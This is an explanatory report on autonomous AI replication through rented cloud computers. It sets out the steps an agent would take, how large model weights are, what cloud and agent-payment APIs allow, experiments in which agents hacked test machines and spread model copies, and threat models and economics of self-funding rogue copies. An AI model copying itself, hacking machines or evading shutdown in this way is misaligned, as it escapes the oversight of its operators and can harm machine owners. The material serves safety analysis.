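# Renting computers by program and what it means for autonomous AI replication

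## What it takes for an AI agent to run a copy of itself on rented computers

In autonomous replication, an AI agent obtains computers and runs working copies of itself on them without human help. An agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out, for instance by typing commands on a computer. Autonomous replication is an old worry in AI safety. People normally deal with a misbehaving program by switching off its machine, but this becomes less effective as copies spread over many machines with different owners. Zhou and Freeman (2026) describe the concern as a model "deploying and propagating itself without human control" in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team.

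Cloud companies rent out computers over the internet and accept orders from software. For example, a shop whose website gets busy in the evening can have a program that automatically starts twenty extra servers at six and stops renting them at midnight. Obtaining and starting computers is called provisioning. An AI agent is also software, so in principle it can place the same orders. How much this helps it run a copy of itself depends on what the copy consists of and what kind of machine it needs.

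### The parts of an agent and the machines it runs on

A language model is a large set of files containing numbers, called weights or parameters, whose values are set by training. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series, stay on servers the company controls, and customers send text to the model and get text back.

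Running a model's weights requires a program called an inference server, which loads them and answers requests sent to the model. The harness is the software that makes the model an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. The harness and the inference server can run on the same machine or on opposite sides of the world.

Large models run at useful speed on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. Each GPU has its own fast memory, separate from the computer's disk, which must hold the model's weights and some working space. A server with plenty of disk space but no GPU can store a large model but will run it very slowly, if at all.

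Cloud companies rent out instances and serverless functions, among other things. An instance is a whole server, virtual or physical. The customer can run any software on it and pays for the time it runs. A serverless function is code that the provider runs on demand, on machines the customer never manages. Software can order either one through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. A secret string called an API key identifies the customer. Anyone who has the key can generally act as the customer, up to the limits of the account, and the bill goes to the account's owner.

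### The chain of steps

A person or a program must complete seven steps to get from one running agent to a second on a rented machine, and then to a third.

| Step | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Money or credit | The agent controls funds or a credit balance that a provider accepts |
| Account and identity | The agent can use an open account that has passed any identity check and may rent the machine it needs |
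| Provisioning | An instance with enough GPU memory and disk is running, and the agent can send it commands |
| Weights | The complete model files are on the new machine |
| Starting the model | The inference server answers requests and the harness on the new machine uses it |
| Keeping it running | The copy works for a stated period despite faults, bills and attempts to shut it down |
| Repeating | The copy itself goes through the earlier steps and produces another working copy |

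An identity check, often called KYC ("know your customer"), is how a provider or bank verifies who a customer is. An agent does not always face one, because developers routinely give agents API keys for ordinary work, and such a key can give access to an existing account with the developer's identity and payment method already attached. The copy then runs on the developer's account, where the developer can see the charge and shut the copy down.

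The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides the steps differently. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses four headings: obtaining weights, obtaining compute, replicating onto compute, and persisting there. AISI's test tasks include passing identity checks and buying a server from a cloud provider.

An agent can start a model server on another machine without producing a working copy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which agents were set to break into test machines and install a model there. A run counted as a success only if the new model answered requests. With Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models tested, the server started in 26 runs but the new model answered in only 6. The experimenters scored separately whether the copy could replicate again, since a copy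 that answers requests may still be unable to make another.

An agent that usually succeeds at each step may still often fail to complete all of them. If it succeeded at each of the seven steps 90% of the time, and the steps were independent, it would complete all seven about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). Real steps are not independent, and an agent can retry some of them. It can restart a broken download and lose only a few minutes, but a failed identity check may close the account permanently. AISI adds that in the real world the agent would also have to stay undetected throughout. For the number of copies to grow, each copy must produce on average more than one further copy before it stops.

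### Three kinds of copy

Air and colleagues define copying as the transfer of prompts, weights and harness. An agent that transfers all three makes an "own-weights copy". It needs a machine with a suitable GPU and must be able to read its own model files or fetch them from elsewhere. Getting the files is easy for an open-weight model, because anyone can download them from public hubs. Zhou and Freeman note that a self-copying program could carry its weights along or download them again on each new machine. An agent running on a closed model would have to steal the weights from the company's servers, which is much harder.

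Once a copy is running on its own set of model weights, it does not depend on any model company, and the developer that published the weights cannot recall them. If the copy is on a rented machine, the cloud provider can still terminate the instance, and so can whoever controls the account or pays for it.

An agent that runs on a closed model can also install somebody else's open model, which produces a substitute-model copy. In Air and colleagues' study, the Claude and GPT models could not transfer their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The GPU requirement is the same as before, but the new copy is only as capable as the installed model, however capable the model that installed it. If Anthropic or OpenAI suspended the original agent, the Qwen copy would keep running. Whether this counts as *self*-replication is partly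 a matter of definition, since the agent has reproduced its instructions and its task more than itself. The distinction makes little difference to anyone trying to shut the copies down.

The simplest way for an agent to copy itself is to keep using a model that a company hosts. In the open-source framework OpenClaw, for example, a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes distinguish one agent from another, and the rest of the software is a free download. To make a copy, the agent transfers the text files to a cheap server, installs the framework and supplies an API key for the hosted model. The copy needs no GPU or model weights of its own, only a key that keeps working and someone who keeps paying.

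Several parties can therefore stop the agent. The host can end the server, and the bank or card company can stop the payments. The model company probably has the most control, because it can revoke the key and, if it learns to recognise the agent's requests, refuse every copy at once. But the harness can switch to another company's model, or to an open-weight model on a GPU machine that no model company controls.

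A self-copying agent can run a model on some machines and query it from others. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by copying itself, and ran it on an isolated test network. When the worm took over a machine with a GPU, it installed an open-weight model there. Copies on weaker machines sent their queries to the machines with GPUs. Those copies relied on a hosted model, but the host was another part of the worm, so no company could cut them off by revoking API access.

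### How large a copy is

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters times the space each one takes. Take a model of 27 billion parameters stored at 2 bytes (16 bits) each, a common format for published weights:

27 billion × 2 bytes = 54 billion bytes = 54 GB

That fits on one data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory and leaves 26 GB for the text the model is working on and the server's overhead. Air and colleagues ran a model of this size, Qwen3.6-27B, on a single 80 GB GPU.

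At 8 bits per byte, the 54 GB file is 432 gigabits, which a connection of 1 gigabit per second can transfer in a little over 7 minutes. Real connections are often slower than their nominal speed, and the agent must also install software, load the weights and check the result. Air and colleagues put a replication at 30 to 60 minutes. Even so, the size of the weights is a much weaker barrier for a model like this than people sometimes assume.

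Quantisation shrinks the model further by storing each parameter in fewer bits, which rounds the numbers off. At 1 byte per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter model takes up 27 GB and takes 3.6 minutes to transfer. At 4 bits, or half a byte, it takes up 13.5 GB, transfers in under 2 minutes and fits on a high-end gaming graphics card. Quantisation loses some accuracy, and the loss tends to grow as the number of bits falls.

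The same arithmetic explains why Qwen3.5-122B-A10B ran on two 80 GB cards. Its files came to about 119 GB, close to 1 byte for each of its 122 billion parameters. At 2 bytes each, the parameters would have taken 244 GB and needed four such cards. The model uses only about 10 billion parameters for any one piece of text (the "A10B" in its name). This reduces the calculation but not the memory needed, because all 122 billion must be loaded.

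Model files tend to be larger than the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter. The blog post *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes putting a 1-billion-parameter model at 4 bits on a cheap home computer. At half a byte per parameter, the file would be 500 MB, but it was 768 MB. Quantised files usually keep some of the numbers at higher precision, which makes them larger.

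Neither the 54 GB model nor its 13.5 GB version fits in a standard serverless function on Lambda, a service of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS limits these functions to 10 GB of packaged software and 10,240 MB of temporary storage. The tutorial site AWS Fundamentals lists a memory limit of 10,240 MB and a maximum run time of 15 minutes. The obstacle is space rather than network speed, since all 54 GB could arrive in about eleven and a half minutes at the default 625 megabits per second.

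A harness would fit easily. The agent files take up 50 KB, while Lambda accepts direct uploads of up to 50 MB, and its 10 GB package has ample room for the framework around them. The function can call a model hosted elsewhere and run for up to 15 minutes at a time. A very small model such as Saxton's would also fit, but smaller models tend to be less capable, and one at that level is far from being able to rent servers. When Saxton's model was given a list of three household devices it was allowed to control, it switched on a garage light that was not on the list.

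### Renting machines and breaking into them

An agent therefore needs a GPU machine to run a 27-billion-parameter model. It can rent one or break into someone else's.

To rent a computer, an agent must complete the first three steps of the chain, which are getting money, opening an account and provisioning a machine. Finding a machine is easy because the provider's catalogue lists GPU instances. But the agent leaves a customer record and runs up a bill, and the provider can end the instance. An agent that breaks into a computer instead must find a vulnerable machine, get into it and gain enough control to install software. It faces no identity check and receives no invoice. Guan and colleagues put the attacker's marginal cost per new infection at zero, because the victims' machines do the computing. But the owner may notice, and most machines on the internet have no useful GPU. Air and colleagues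 think that finding GPU servers that are both reachable and exploitable is probably the main bottleneck for this route outside the laboratory.

Evidence that an agent can hack into computers does not show that it can rent them, or vice versa. In one experiment, Air and colleagues had a model copy itself across four cloud machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers had rented the machines and planted security weaknesses in them, and the agent's job was to break in. The experiment did not test whether the agent could open an account or pay for GPU time.

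The two routes also need different defences. Stricter identity checks at cloud companies do little to stop an agent from breaking into a university's servers, and patching those servers doesn't stop it from renting computers with a working credit card. Once an agent controls a suitable machine, moving the weights and starting the inference server are much the same whoever owns it. Keeping the copy running differs more, because a copy on a rented machine has to survive billing and account reviews, while the owner of a hacked machine may wipe it at any time.

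### Being able to replicate and trying to

Air and colleagues explicitly distinguish whether a model can replicate if it tries (capability) from whether it tries without being told to (propensity). They measure only capability, because their prompt told the agent to break in and copy the model.

Definitions of self-replication do not always separate capability from propensity. One passage of AISI's report describes it as models creating copies of themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so", which includes propensity in the definition. Elsewhere AISI describes it only as models creating copies that can replicate across the internet. AISI's tests score how well a model performs set tasks such as buying compute, not how often it would copy itself unprompted.

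Willingness to obey falls between capability and propensity. A model may be able to copy itself but refuse the instruction, so Air and colleagues leave refused runs out of their success rates. Refusals offer little protection with open-weight models, because whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away. A person who deliberately releases a self-copying agent also supplies the motive in the prompt, so capability is almost all that matters in that case. An agent that replicates on its own initiative would need the propensity as well.

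## What cloud services let a program do

An agent needs less skill to rent a computer when cloud companies have reduced more of the work to simple requests. The companies document these requests in detail, and the documentation is good evidence of what a service accepts, since customers' programs would fail if it were wrong. The companies' claims about what AI agents can do with their services are marketing and need independent support.

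### Renting a server through an API

Programs have been able to rent servers since 24 August 2006, when AWS opened a test version of EC2, its server rental service. A customer's program started a virtual server by sending a request to EC2's API over the web. Each server had 1.75 GB of memory and cost 10 cents an hour. According to *Amazon EC2 Beta* (AWS, 2006), an account could run up to 20 servers, or more by special arrangement. At first the API was the only way to use the service. Amazon added a web interface for people about three years later, according to *History of APIs* (kinlane, 2011).

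GPU rental now works in much the same way. Runpod, which rents out GPUs, has an API that lets a program create and manage servers, storage and serverless services and retrieve billing data without opening the website. GPU marketplaces list machines in many data centres at prices that change with supply and demand, and a program can search the listings as easily as a person can.

To rent a GPU server, a program first requests a list of available machines, usually filtered by GPU type, memory and price. It then requests one of them, specifying the disk space and the packaged software to load. The provider returns an identifier for the new server. Loading the software typically takes a few minutes, so the program checks the server's status at intervals until it is ready. The program then connects over the network and can use the server like any other computer. The provider charges by the second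 or by the hour until the program deletes the server. On many services, stopping a server without deleting it ends the GPU charge but not the disk charge.

These requests are short and well documented, but an API will carry out a request even if it is a bad decision. If an agent orders a GPU with 24 GB of memory for a model whose weights take up 54 GB, the provider will deliver it and charge for it. Servers also sometimes fail to start, for example when the software crashes or the host machine loses its connection. An agent that waits indefinitely for such a server may keep paying for the server's disk.

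Runpod's customers pay from a credit balance, and Runpod won't start a server unless the balance covers at least an hour of running it. When the balance reaches zero, Runpod stops the account's servers. If a server has a network volume, which is storage separate from any one machine, it keeps its data. Otherwise, Runpod permanently deletes the server and its contents, and a copy of an agent on it would lose its weights, its harness and any notes. The account's owner can guard against this by switching on automatic payment, which charges a saved card when the balance runs low, at most once an hour.

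### Serverless functions and GPU endpoints

AWS (2014) introduced Lambda on 13 November 2014 as a way to run code within milliseconds of an event, such as a picture upload. The customer uploads the code once and chooses what triggers it. The customer has no server to wait for or delete, and pays nothing for computing while the code is idle.

In exchange, the customer accepts limits on time and memory and cannot count on data staying on the machine between runs. AWS's *Lambda quotas* describes the service as meant for short tasks "that do not retain or rely upon state between invocations". A harness running there would have to keep its notes in a separate storage service, reading them at the start of each run and saving them before the 15-minute time limit. DigitalOcean's *Functions Limits* lists the same time limit, with at most 1 GB of memory and 48 MB of code. Files on the local disk may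 remain between runs, but DigitalOcean does not guarantee it.

AWS has since added services that relax some of these limits. Durable functions save a job's progress so it can continue across several runs, with up to 100 MB of saved data per job. That is 2,000 times the 50 KB of text files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. AWS also offers MicroVMs, small virtual machines that run for up to eight hours.

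A large model needs a serverless GPU endpoint. The customer supplies the packaged software, including an inference server, and chooses the types of GPU. The provider returns an address that accepts requests. When a request arrives, the provider starts a worker, one running copy of the software on a GPU machine. The worker loads the model, answers, waits briefly for more requests and shuts down. On an endpoint set up through Runpod's website, the wait is 5 seconds by default. The customer can pay to keep a worker running all the time, which removes the startup delay but gives up most of the saving over renting a server.

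Runpod stops a worker that takes too long to get ready, by default after 420 seconds. Downloading the 54 GB model from the earlier calculation alone takes 432 seconds at 1 gigabit per second, so a worker that downloaded it afresh would miss the deadline. The customer can raise the limit or choose a model that Runpod has already stored close to its machines. In the second case, Runpod has largely handled the weights step of replication. DigitalOcean's 1-Click Models put a working open model on a rented GPU server with no additional set-up, so the customer doesn't have to configure the inference server either.

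The time limit for one piece of work varies widely between services. Modal, which sells serverless computing, allows 5 minutes by default and 24 hours at most. It may also interrupt a run, in which case it restarts the work automatically. Google Cloud's *Set task timeout for jobs* gives a maximum of seven days, but only one hour for tasks that use a GPU.

| Service | Longest single run |
|---|---|
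| AWS Lambda function | 15 minutes, or 90 minutes for some background jobs on Managed Instances |
| AWS Lambda MicroVM | 8 hours |
| DigitalOcean function | 15 minutes |
| Modal function | 24 hours |
| Google Cloud job | 7 days per task, or 1 hour with a GPU |
| Runpod serverless GPU job | 7 days |

An agent could outlast any of these limits if a schedule or an incoming request started a new run each time. But if an endpoint gets no requests for three days, Runpod cuts the number of workers the endpoint can start to two, and after seven days to zero. Any request before then restarts the count of idle days. After a cut, the number stays down until the customer raises it.

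### Tools and hosting for agents

All these services were designed for ordinary software, whose programmers read the documentation and write the requests in advance. Since late 2025, cloud companies have added services for language models, which have to work out the requests as they go.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to give models tools. An MCP server gives the agent's harness a list of tools, each with a description and the inputs it needs. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs. The server then makes the matching API call on the customer's account and returns the result.

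AWS made its MCP server generally available on 6 May 2026, after previewing it at its re:Invent conference in 2025 (AWS, 2026). AWS says one tool on the server can carry out more than 15,000 AWS operations with the user's existing credentials. Another tool searches the current documentation. Runpod released its own MCP server in early June, according to Runpod's *Developers need AI agent infrastructure now* (2026).

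Runpod's server has about fifty tools, for jobs such as renting a machine, looking up GPU prices, reading logs and reviewing spending. If an agent makes the common mistake of trying to rent a machine without naming a type of GPU, the tool returns an error that points to the list of GPUs, so the agent doesn't unknowingly end up with one without a GPU.

Connecting an agent to such a server used to require editing settings files by hand. Runpod now supplies a guided installer that finds the agent software on a computer and writes the settings for it. The company also publishes set-up instructions written for agents.

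With managed agent hosting, the cloud provider runs the agent's harness. AWS opened its version, AgentCore, to all customers on 13 October 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2025) says customers can run agents built on any framework or model without managing infrastructure. By October 2026 DigitalOcean also offered a service called Managed Agents, which runs agents and controls what they may do. If an agent uses a hosted model, a copy of it could run on a service like this instead of on a cheap server.

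### Accounts and payments for agents

On 30 April 2026 Cloudflare, which hosts websites and protects them from attack, announced that agents could open accounts with it, buy domain names and put software online (Cloudflare, 2026). An agent does this through Stripe Projects, a tool from the payments company Stripe, by selecting a service from a catalogue. Stripe vouches for the user's identity, and Cloudflare opens an account if the user doesn't have one, then issues an API token. Stripe also sends Cloudflare a payment token, which lets Cloudflare bill the user without revealing a card number to the agent.

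An agent can create a Cloudflare account, but the account belongs to a person who has signed in to Stripe and who must accept Cloudflare's terms. Stripe's list of more than 60 participating providers does not include Runpod. Most of the listed providers sell parts of a web application, such as hosting, databases and analytics.

Other new services let agents spend money directly. On 7 May 2026, AWS previewed one in partnership with Stripe and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase (AWS, *Agents that transact*, 2026). It became generally available on 18 August (AWS, *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026). Agents can use it to pay for web pages, data and online tools, often a few cents at a time.

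A longer post on the same release, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*, explains how the payments work. The web has long had a little-used error code, 402, which means "payment required". Under a protocol called x402, a seller's server returns this code when an agent asks for something that costs money. AWS's payment service checks the price against the agent's remaining budget and, if there is enough left, signs a payment from a wallet of stablecoins. These are digital tokens whose value tracks a currency such as the dollar. The agent then gets what it asked for. The seller can charge a fixed price, or the agent can authorise a maximum and pay for what it uses. AWS suggests the second method for computing and for text from language models. The service also supports a newer standard, the Machine Payment Protocol, from Stripe and Tempo.

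A person has to fund the wallet, by card or with stablecoins, and then explicitly give the agent permission to spend. AWS advertises agents that pay "autonomously", which here means that no one has to approve individual purchases.

### What a person still supplies

Every documented process depends on a person at some point, although the person may have done their part weeks before the agent starts work.

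| What the agent needs | Where it comes from in the documented process |
|---|---|
| Account | A person opens it, or the agent opens one using a person's Stripe sign-in or email inbox |
| Sign-in | A person approves access in a browser or sets up an API key beforehand |
| Payment method | A person adds a card, buys credit or funds a wallet |
| Spending limit | The provider sets a default, which a person can change |
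| Higher quotas | A person asks the provider, though AWS raises some quotas automatically as use grows |

In its instructions for agents, Runpod labels the browser sign-in a "User step". If no user is present, the agent needs an API key that somebody has already set up, and without one it should stop and report that the key is missing. Agents can also open an account with a code sent by email, but Runpod tells them to inform the user first and to use only an inbox that the user has connected for them.

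Instructions like these work only if the agent follows them, but Runpod enforces its credit requirement by refusing to start a server on an account without enough credit. A new account is therefore of little use for replication until somebody pays, no matter how the agent got it. Identity checks and account closures can also stop an agent at this stage.

Spending limits also work without the agent's cooperation, but some are high. Runpod's default is $80 an hour across the account, and the company says only a human can raise it. At that rate, an agent would spend $3,840 over a 48-hour weekend. The credit balance may run out much sooner, unless the owner has switched on automatic payment.

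Stripe's default limit is $100 a month for each provider, so an agent using three providers could spend $300 a month, according to Stripe's documentation. AWS's payment service has a narrower limit that covers a single session and expires at a set time.

Quotas limit how many machines or functions an account can run. Lambda normally allows 1,000 simultaneous runs, and AWS can increase this to tens of thousands on request. New accounts start lower, but AWS raises their limits automatically as they use the service. Raising a quota is therefore one of the few items on the list that may need no human decision, at least up to the normal limit.

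The account's owner can also restrict what the agent can do. On AWS, the owner can limit the MCP server to looking things up while keeping the power to start and delete machines, and AWS logs the calls. Runpod advises customers to give agents a key with fewer permissions than an ordinary API key and to require confirmation before anything is deleted. So two agents running the same model on the same cloud may have very different powers, depending on how carefully someone set up their accounts.

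### What the new tools add for a model that stays the same

A published open model can become better at renting computers without any change to its weights, because the services it can use improve. A model downloaded in early 2025 can use an MCP server from 2026, as long as its harness supports the protocol and the model is good enough at using tools. The model then doesn't have to navigate a web page designed for people, and it can look up how a particular API works in the tool descriptions and documentation search instead of relying on its training.

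In a small AWS demonstration, an employee asked Claude Opus 4.6 how to store embeddings, a kind of numerical data, on the company's storage service. The model suggested five workable methods but left out a product that AWS had launched after the model's training data ended. With the MCP server connected, the same model searched the documentation and recommended the new product.

This comparison of one model with and without the tool uses a single question, chosen by the company that makes the tool. The question tests whether the model can look something up, not whether it can rent a server. A useful experiment, which AWS's post doesn't report, would repeatedly give one model the same set of provisioning tasks with and without the tool. It would measure how often the model got a suitable machine, how much it spent and how often a person had to step in.

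Runpod's usage figures show that in the week of 17 August 2026, agents made more than half of the calls made through its command-line tool, which people operate by typing. Runpod had built the tool for programs in general and had never promoted it for agents. That suggests many agents could manage with an older interface, so the gain from MCP may be modest. But Runpod attributes much of the growth to features that help software read the tool's output, such as consistent error codes, and the figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

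Agents' share of traffic depends heavily on what one counts. In the week of 3 August, they accounted for only 0.53% of Runpod's total API traffic, a record high. Runpod recognises agents on its command-line tool by a label attached to their calls, so it would miss any that didn't send one.

More than 98% of the customers whose agents sent requests also used Runpod by hand in the same week. Runpod concludes that agents work alongside people rather than replacing them. The figure fits that conclusion but doesn't show whether anyone was watching the agent. A customer whose agent sends a single request in a week counts as an "agent user". The remaining accounts, fewer than 2%, had no manual activity that week. They could include agents working alone, but an automated job that a programmer set up earlier would look the same.

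An agent with a perfect interface would still lack funds and an identity of its own. It would also have to judge how much memory a model needs, whether a machine is worth its price and when to give up on a server that won't start, though good documentation and error messages can help with all of these. When Stripe announced an expansion of Stripe Projects, it wrote that agents can now write code independently but that tasks such as setting up accounts and provisioning infrastructure are "still too hard for agents to do on their own". Stripe has a product to sell for those tasks, so its assessment isn't neutral. Even with that product, a person has to sign in and provide the payment card.

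## Threat models and the cost of self-supporting copies

In the documented ways of renting a computer, a person provides the money. An agent without a sponsor would have to earn enough to cover its own rent and pay for another copy. Much of the debate about autonomous replication is about whether an agent could do this, and how far its copies would spread if it did.

### METR's case for rogue replication

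METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). A system with this capability can, among other things, make money by itself and use money or other resources to get more computing power. It doesn't have to be able to steal its own weights, because METR wanted the threshold to help bound the risk even if the weights had already leaked. An open-weight model is always in a similar position, since anyone can download its weights.

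A threat model describes, step by step, how some harm could come about. METR published one for autonomous replication, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, in November 2024. In outline, copies of a model outside its developer's control earn money, legally or illegally, and spend it on GPUs. Each copy pays for further copies, so the population grows. The copies spread out so that the authorities can't stop them all by closing one site.

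METR's authors found no decisive barrier to this process. This is a weaker claim than that the process would probably succeed, because several partial obstacles can together stop most copies. The authors disagreed about how large a rogue population could become, and METR gave the replication threshold lower priority than other dangers. A year later, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) had no separate heading for replication. It listed work on industry-wide risk from loss of control, on autonomous capabilities and the automation of AI research, and on monitoring AI behaviour.

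The evidence on whether AI models can replicate autonomously is thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Only two of the studies covered autonomous replication. One gave weak evidence that models have the capability and the other gave weak evidence that they don't, so the reviewers rated the evidence "Speculative". No other property received that rating. It describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event, and covers models only up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues add that realistic evidence for the most dangerous properties may be impossible to get responsibly. For example, nobody can responsibly release a self-copying agent on the open internet to see how far it gets.

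### Would rogue copies matter?

Some critics accept that a few rogue copies might survive but doubt that they would matter much. The copies would operate on the fringes of society, with people constantly trying to find them and shut them down. Lawful AI companies would have far more GPUs, so the copies would struggle to keep up with progress in AI. Those companies and their customers will also run millions of other agents, some of them in sensitive jobs such as AI research. A misaligned agent in one of those jobs could probably do more damage than a rogue copy that has to earn money to rent its computers.

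Defenders of the threat model reply that rogue copies don't always have to keep up with AI companies. If the companies agreed to slow down because their models had become dangerous, the agreement would not bind the rogue copies, which might then catch up. Critics answer that a world able to organise such a slowdown could also cut off most of the rogue agents' computing power. But a slowdown requires the cooperation of a fairly small number of companies with known addresses, while the agents could be anywhere. Copies could also adopt each new open-weight model as it came out, which would give them some of the benefit of other people's research.

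The two sides also disagree about policing. An agent that buys compute has to deal with businesses that keep records, and the more it spends, the easier it is to notice. Critics therefore think it would be easier to stop an agent from buying compute than from making money. Defenders point out that many firms in many countries sell and rent GPUs, so strict rules in one country wouldn't stop an agent from getting them in another. They concede that governments could probably keep rogue agents away from most of the world's GPUs, but claim that agents of roughly human ability would be hard to eliminate completely.

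Computer crime offers a partial precedent. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay published in March 2026 by the blogger eggsyntax, cites the malicious program Emotet. Law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year. Emotet had human criminals behind it, though, and an agent on its own would have to recover without human help.

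Competition may be a bigger problem for self-supporting copies than the police. A lawful company can run agents that sell their work and order more servers as business grows, with an owner who can switch them off. If enough companies do this, they will push down the price of the work or push up the price of GPUs until little profit is left. A rogue copy would face the same prices plus the cost of hiding. This argument is strong for honest work done on rented machines, but weaker for agents that commit crimes, since lawful firms don't compete for that income, and for worms like the one Guan and colleagues built, which pay no rent.

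### When a copy can pay its rent

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, state the break-even condition for an agent that supports itself. Over some period, such as a week, its expected income must at least equal the sum of five costs:

expected income ≥ model use + tools + cloud servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

If a copy earns w dollars an hour and its running costs total c dollars an hour, it saves w − c dollars an hour. It can fund a second copy only if w is greater than c. If starting that copy costs K dollars, saving enough takes K/(w − c) hours.

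Suppose that a GPU with 80 GB of memory rents for $2 an hour and that the copy has no other costs. Real prices vary by provider and with demand, but a single price keeps the sums simple. Rent comes to $48 a day, or $1,440 for 30 days. Suppose also that the agent gives each new copy a day's rent as a reserve and pays for one hour of set-up, the upper end of Air and colleagues' estimate. Then K is $48 + $2 = $50.

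| Income per hour | Saved per hour | Time to fund a second copy |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | −$0.50 | Never |
| $2.00 | $0 | Never |
| $2.10 | $0.10 | 500 hours (about 3 weeks) |
| $3.00 | $1.00 | 50 hours |
| $4.00 | $2.00 | 25 hours |

Near the break-even point, small changes in income or rent have a large effect on the speed of copying. At a rent of $2.00 an hour, raising a copy's income from $2.10 to $3.00 an hour makes copying ten times as fast. If the rent then rose to $2.50, the copy would save only 50 cents an hour and need $62.50 for the next copy, so it would take 125 hours instead of 50.

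The formula uses average income, but a copy has to pay its bills every day. With a reserve of $48, it can run for 24 hours without income before it would lose the server and perhaps its files. An agent with irregular income would therefore need a larger reserve, which raises K and slows copying further.

A copy can run at a loss if somebody else pays for it. People might fund one for profit, out of curiosity or because they believe in the project. Qu and colleagues expect early self-supporting agents to share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer part of their profits, because this gives the developer a reason to build them. A shared wallet also lets the developer stop the copies by withdrawing the money.

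### What agents have earned so far

Qu and colleagues report one case in which an agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is at most 10 cents a post, or about $1.19 an hour over the week's 168 hours. They also say that M2.5, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations. At that rate, an agent working all week would have made about $32 before other expenses. On the $2-an-hour GPU, it would have lost about $136. One week of one agent's income doesn't show that the income would last, or that a second copy publishing another 2,000 posts would earn as much.

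The Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark, provides a broader test by giving agents complete paid freelance projects, such as 3D animation, game development and architectural design. In the results that Qu and colleagues cite, even a leading agent, Manus, succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, or 1 in 40. If each attempt cost $5, the agent would spend $200 per completed project and need an average fee of at least that much to break even. Few clients would keep hiring a freelancer who failed 39 times for each success. At a success rate of 25%, the break-even fee would fall to $20.

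These results are from 2025, and models have improved a lot since. The benchmark also averages over many kinds of work, while an agent supporting itself could choose the kind it did best. Qu and colleagues note that agents are much stronger on narrower tasks such as writing code. An agent with a low average score could therefore still earn enough to support itself from one small niche, if that niche had enough customers.

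*Personality Self-Replicators* describes more informal experiments, in which people have set agents to work on prediction markets, gig jobs, job applications and cryptocurrency token launches. Many of these attempts fail and some succeed, but it is hard to separate results from hype because one of the products being sold is a guide to making money with OpenClaw.

*AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes a simulated economy in which agents need energy to keep operating and can produce resources to get it. Without explicit economic instructions, the agents produced things of value, traded and gave each other temporary support. This is some evidence that agents will look for resources they need to keep operating. It is weak evidence about whether they can earn real money, because the simulation has no outside customers who can refuse to pay.

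An agent must also avoid serious mistakes for a long time. Suppose it has a 1% chance each day of an error that ends the business, such as spending its reserve on the wrong machine. It would have a 74% chance of surviving 30 days (0.99³⁰) but less than a 3% chance of surviving a year. Qu and colleagues regard long-term reliability as a central technical bottleneck because agents build on their own earlier output, so small errors can accumulate.

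*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares the length of tasks models can handle with the length replication would require. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% success rate on software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The estimated threshold for autonomous replication was tasks lasting weeks. Newer models can do longer tasks, so the gap is smaller now. A high score on long software tasks wouldn't show that an agent can find customers.

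For open-weight models, the most useful figure would be profit, meaning what a model earns on real work minus the full cost of running it. Qu and colleagues found no comprehensive benchmark that measures income and costs together. Without one, a model that completes many jobs can look good even if each job costs more to run than the customer pays. Such losses are a real possibility because agent frameworks such as OpenClaw can use a great deal of text from the model.

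### The reproduction number

*The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that once an AI can replicate reliably, shutting down servers becomes ineffective. Whether that is true depends on whether copies multiply faster than people shut them down. Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, R, to measure the spread of infections, and it can be applied here as the average number of working copies that each copy makes before it stops running. The population tends to grow when R is above 1 and declines when R is below 1, even if some copies still replicate.

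The copy in the table that earns $3 an hour can fund another every 50 hours. If copies last 100 hours on average, R is about 100/50 = 2. If providers shut copies down faster, so that they last only 40 hours on average, R falls to 0.8. Failed attempts also lower R. If only half the new copies work, R in the 100-hour case falls from 2 to 1.

Starting from 100 copies, the later generations would look like this:

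| Generation | R = 0.8 | R = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 120 |
| 2 | 64 | 144 |
| 5 | 33 | 249 |
| 10 | 11 | 619 |

Qu and colleagues express the same condition with rates. A family of copies persists if it starts new ones faster than others take them down. In one example, each copy starts 0.02 new copies an hour and has a 0.025 chance of being lost each hour, so R = 0.02 / 0.025 = 0.8.

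A release can still do harm when R is below 1. With R = 0.8, the original 100 copies lead to a total of about 500, including the originals, before they die out (100/(1 − 0.8)). If the model is open-weight, anyone can then download the files and start again.

An R above 1 doesn't guarantee growth either, because a single copy may be stopped before it makes another. If the two rates stay constant and copies succeed or fail independently, one copy and all its descendants eventually die out with probability 1/R. For R = 1.2, that is 83%. With ten separate starting copies, the chance that all ten and their descendants die out is about 16%.

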